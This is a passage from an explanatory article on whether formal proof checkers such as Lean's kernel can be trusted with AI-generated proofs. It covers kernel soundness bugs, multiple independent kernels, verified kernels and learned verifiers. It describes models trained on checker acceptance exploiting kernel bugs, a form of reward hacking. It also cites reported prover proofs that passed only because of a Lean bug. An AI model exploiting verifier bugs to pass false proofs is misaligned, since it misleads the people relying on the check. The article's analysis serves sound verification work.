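Few people would trigger these kernel bugs by accident. Lean's ordinary front end rejects the ill-formed expression in the Collatz "disproof", so someone has to use *metaprogramming*, code that runs while Lean reads a file, to send the definition straight to the kernel. The counter bug required at least 18 gigabytes of free memory and more references to one object than a 32-bit counter can hold. According to the release notes, the three bugs that OpenAI's models found matter only when a proof comes from an untrusted source.

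A model rewarded whenever the checker accepts is an untrusted source of proofs. Suppose one honest proof in a billion triggers a bug in the checker's kernel. Over a million honest proofs, the chance of even one false acceptance is about 0.1 percent. But a model that has found the bug can use it every time, on any false claim, so a kernel that is almost perfectly reliable on honest proofs is useless for checking that model's proofs.

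There is already some evidence that training can lead models to such flaws. Before version 4.20.0, Lean's `apply?` command could report success although the kernel had not checked the theorem in the ordinary way. Ammanamanchi and colleagues trace at least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning, to this bug. If training rewards every reported success, it also reinforces those that come from a bug, even if the model cannot distinguish them from valid proofs.

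In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (2026), two practitioners, Max and Thomas, make a $256 bet. Max wins if, within a year, an AI-generated Lean proof of a notable result turns out to be flawed after at least two experienced Lean users have examined it and 48 hours have passed. Both expect more soundness bugs and expect models to exploit them. Thomas bets against Max because an exploit has to look normal however people inspect it. For example, when someone converts the bad definition in the Collatz "disproof" back into ordinary source code, Lean rejects it before it reaches the kernel. He worries more about small exploits inside enormous proofs, and models can now write proofs of 100 million lines.

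### Shrinking the trusted base

A small kernel keeps the code that searches for proofs out of the trusted base. A reply in the Rocq forum thread *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?* adds that this holds only if the code does not corrupt the kernel's memory.

Users can also run several kernels, but this helps only if the kernels fail on different proofs. The Collatz "disproof" passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, because that version had an unrelated bug. The kernel lean4lean had the same bug as the official one because its developers had ported that part of the code. One of the three bugs that OpenAI's models found also affected nanoda. Still, getting a false proof past two kernels usually requires finding two bugs that work on the same proof.

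*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four additional kernels that Lean has included since October 2026. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved it consistent under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner. The theorem is that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche cannot accept a contradiction. This assumes that the set theory is consistent, and the official Lean kernel checked the proof.

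Con-leche still depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, where the bug from the lean-zip experiment was found. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. A compiler bug would now have to affect both versions to go unnoticed. Con-leche checks the 2.5 million or so lines of Lean's main mathematical library in about 100 seconds, but the current rechecking method does not scale to the largest projects, which have passed 50 million lines.

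Another safeguard is to compare what the model returns with what it received. Lean's `comparator` tool exports the finished proof and checks that it proves the original statement using only standard axioms. RAINFALL's check for altered programs serves the same purpose. Neither comparison helps if the kernel is wrong, and The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that `comparator` did not catch the Collatz bug.

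A list of the axioms a proof uses can also miss a problem. Lean's list exposed the short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem because `native_decide` adds its own axiom, but the corresponding list for the Rocq bug in OSV's *CVE-2026-72714* showed no assumptions.

For narrower tasks, the checker can be very simple. *Crosscheck I* (Dall'Olio, 2026) presents a checker for upper bounds on a program's resource use and proves it sound in Lean. Its certificates include invariants and the multipliers needed to derive one inequality from others. For example, to show that x − 3 ≥ 0 and n − x ≥ 0 imply n − 3 ≥ 0, the certificate gives the multipliers 1 and 1, and the checker adds the two inequalities. The checker uses only whole-number arithmetic, so it needs no SMT solver and has no rounding errors. It can also compare a certificate with a separate description of the source code, which guards against mistakes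 by the tool that translated the program.

People still have to review the specification. This is usually far less work than reviewing the proof, but they also have to read the definitions it uses. Models can help find suspicious statements. In Ammanamanchi and colleagues' test on 92 problems with known defects, GPT-5.2 caught 91 percent of the errors, but only 24 percent of its warnings were right, so a person has to make the final decision. Such reviews often lag behind the proofs. About 45 percent of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that nobody had yet systematically run the tests that AI-written Lean code needs.

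### Could a learned verdict be the better bet?

Hand-written verifiers are sound in theory, but their implementations may contain undiscovered bugs. We can measure their error rates on the same programs used to test learned verifiers, so having a measured error rate is a weak reason to prefer a learned verdict. In Li and Song's memory-safety tests, for example, CPAchecker missed no bugs, while both language models missed some.

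Specification errors provide a better argument. Suppose, using invented figures, that the formal specification permits the fault in 2 percent of faulty programs. A perfect checker would accept all of these, while a model given the code and a description in English might accept only 1 percent of faulty programs and so be safer. Nobody seems to have measured the real rates for ordinary software, but the model could plausibly be safer where specifications are hard to write. A model can also judge programs for which the checker returns "unknown", or code that calls a library whose source is missing, which would often otherwise go unverified.

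Users can instead require both to accept. If the 2 percent and 1 percent errors were independent, only 0.02 percent of faulty programs would pass. The errors probably overlap, because an ambiguous description can mislead both the person who writes the specification and the model. A learned verdict also has its own trusted base, which includes the network's weights and the software and hardware that run it.

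The best argument for exact checkers is that people can locate and fix their bugs. After the Collatz "disproof", developers could point to the missing check, add it, and test other kernels for the same mistake. Anyone with a stored proof can run it through the corrected kernel, and if it passes, that bug is no longer a reason to doubt the proof. The run of bugs in 2026 suggests that more remain, but each fix permanently removes one way for a false proof to be accepted, and a consistency proof like con-leche's rules out a whole class of programming mistakes.

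When a learned verifier wrongly accepts a program, there is usually no single faulty line to correct, because the error depends on many weights at once. Developers can add the program to the training data, but retraining may change the verdicts on other programs, so they have to measure the error rate again. The old "holds" verdicts also have no certificates to recheck. Developers can run the new model on the same programs, but its agreement would not prove those verdicts correct.

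It seems reasonable to trust a learned verifier when the people writing the programs are not trying to fool it, no exact verifier can settle the question, and an occasional mistake is acceptable. If a generator is trained to pass the learned verifier, the measured error rate no longer applies, and an exact checker is the better choice even though it may have bugs.
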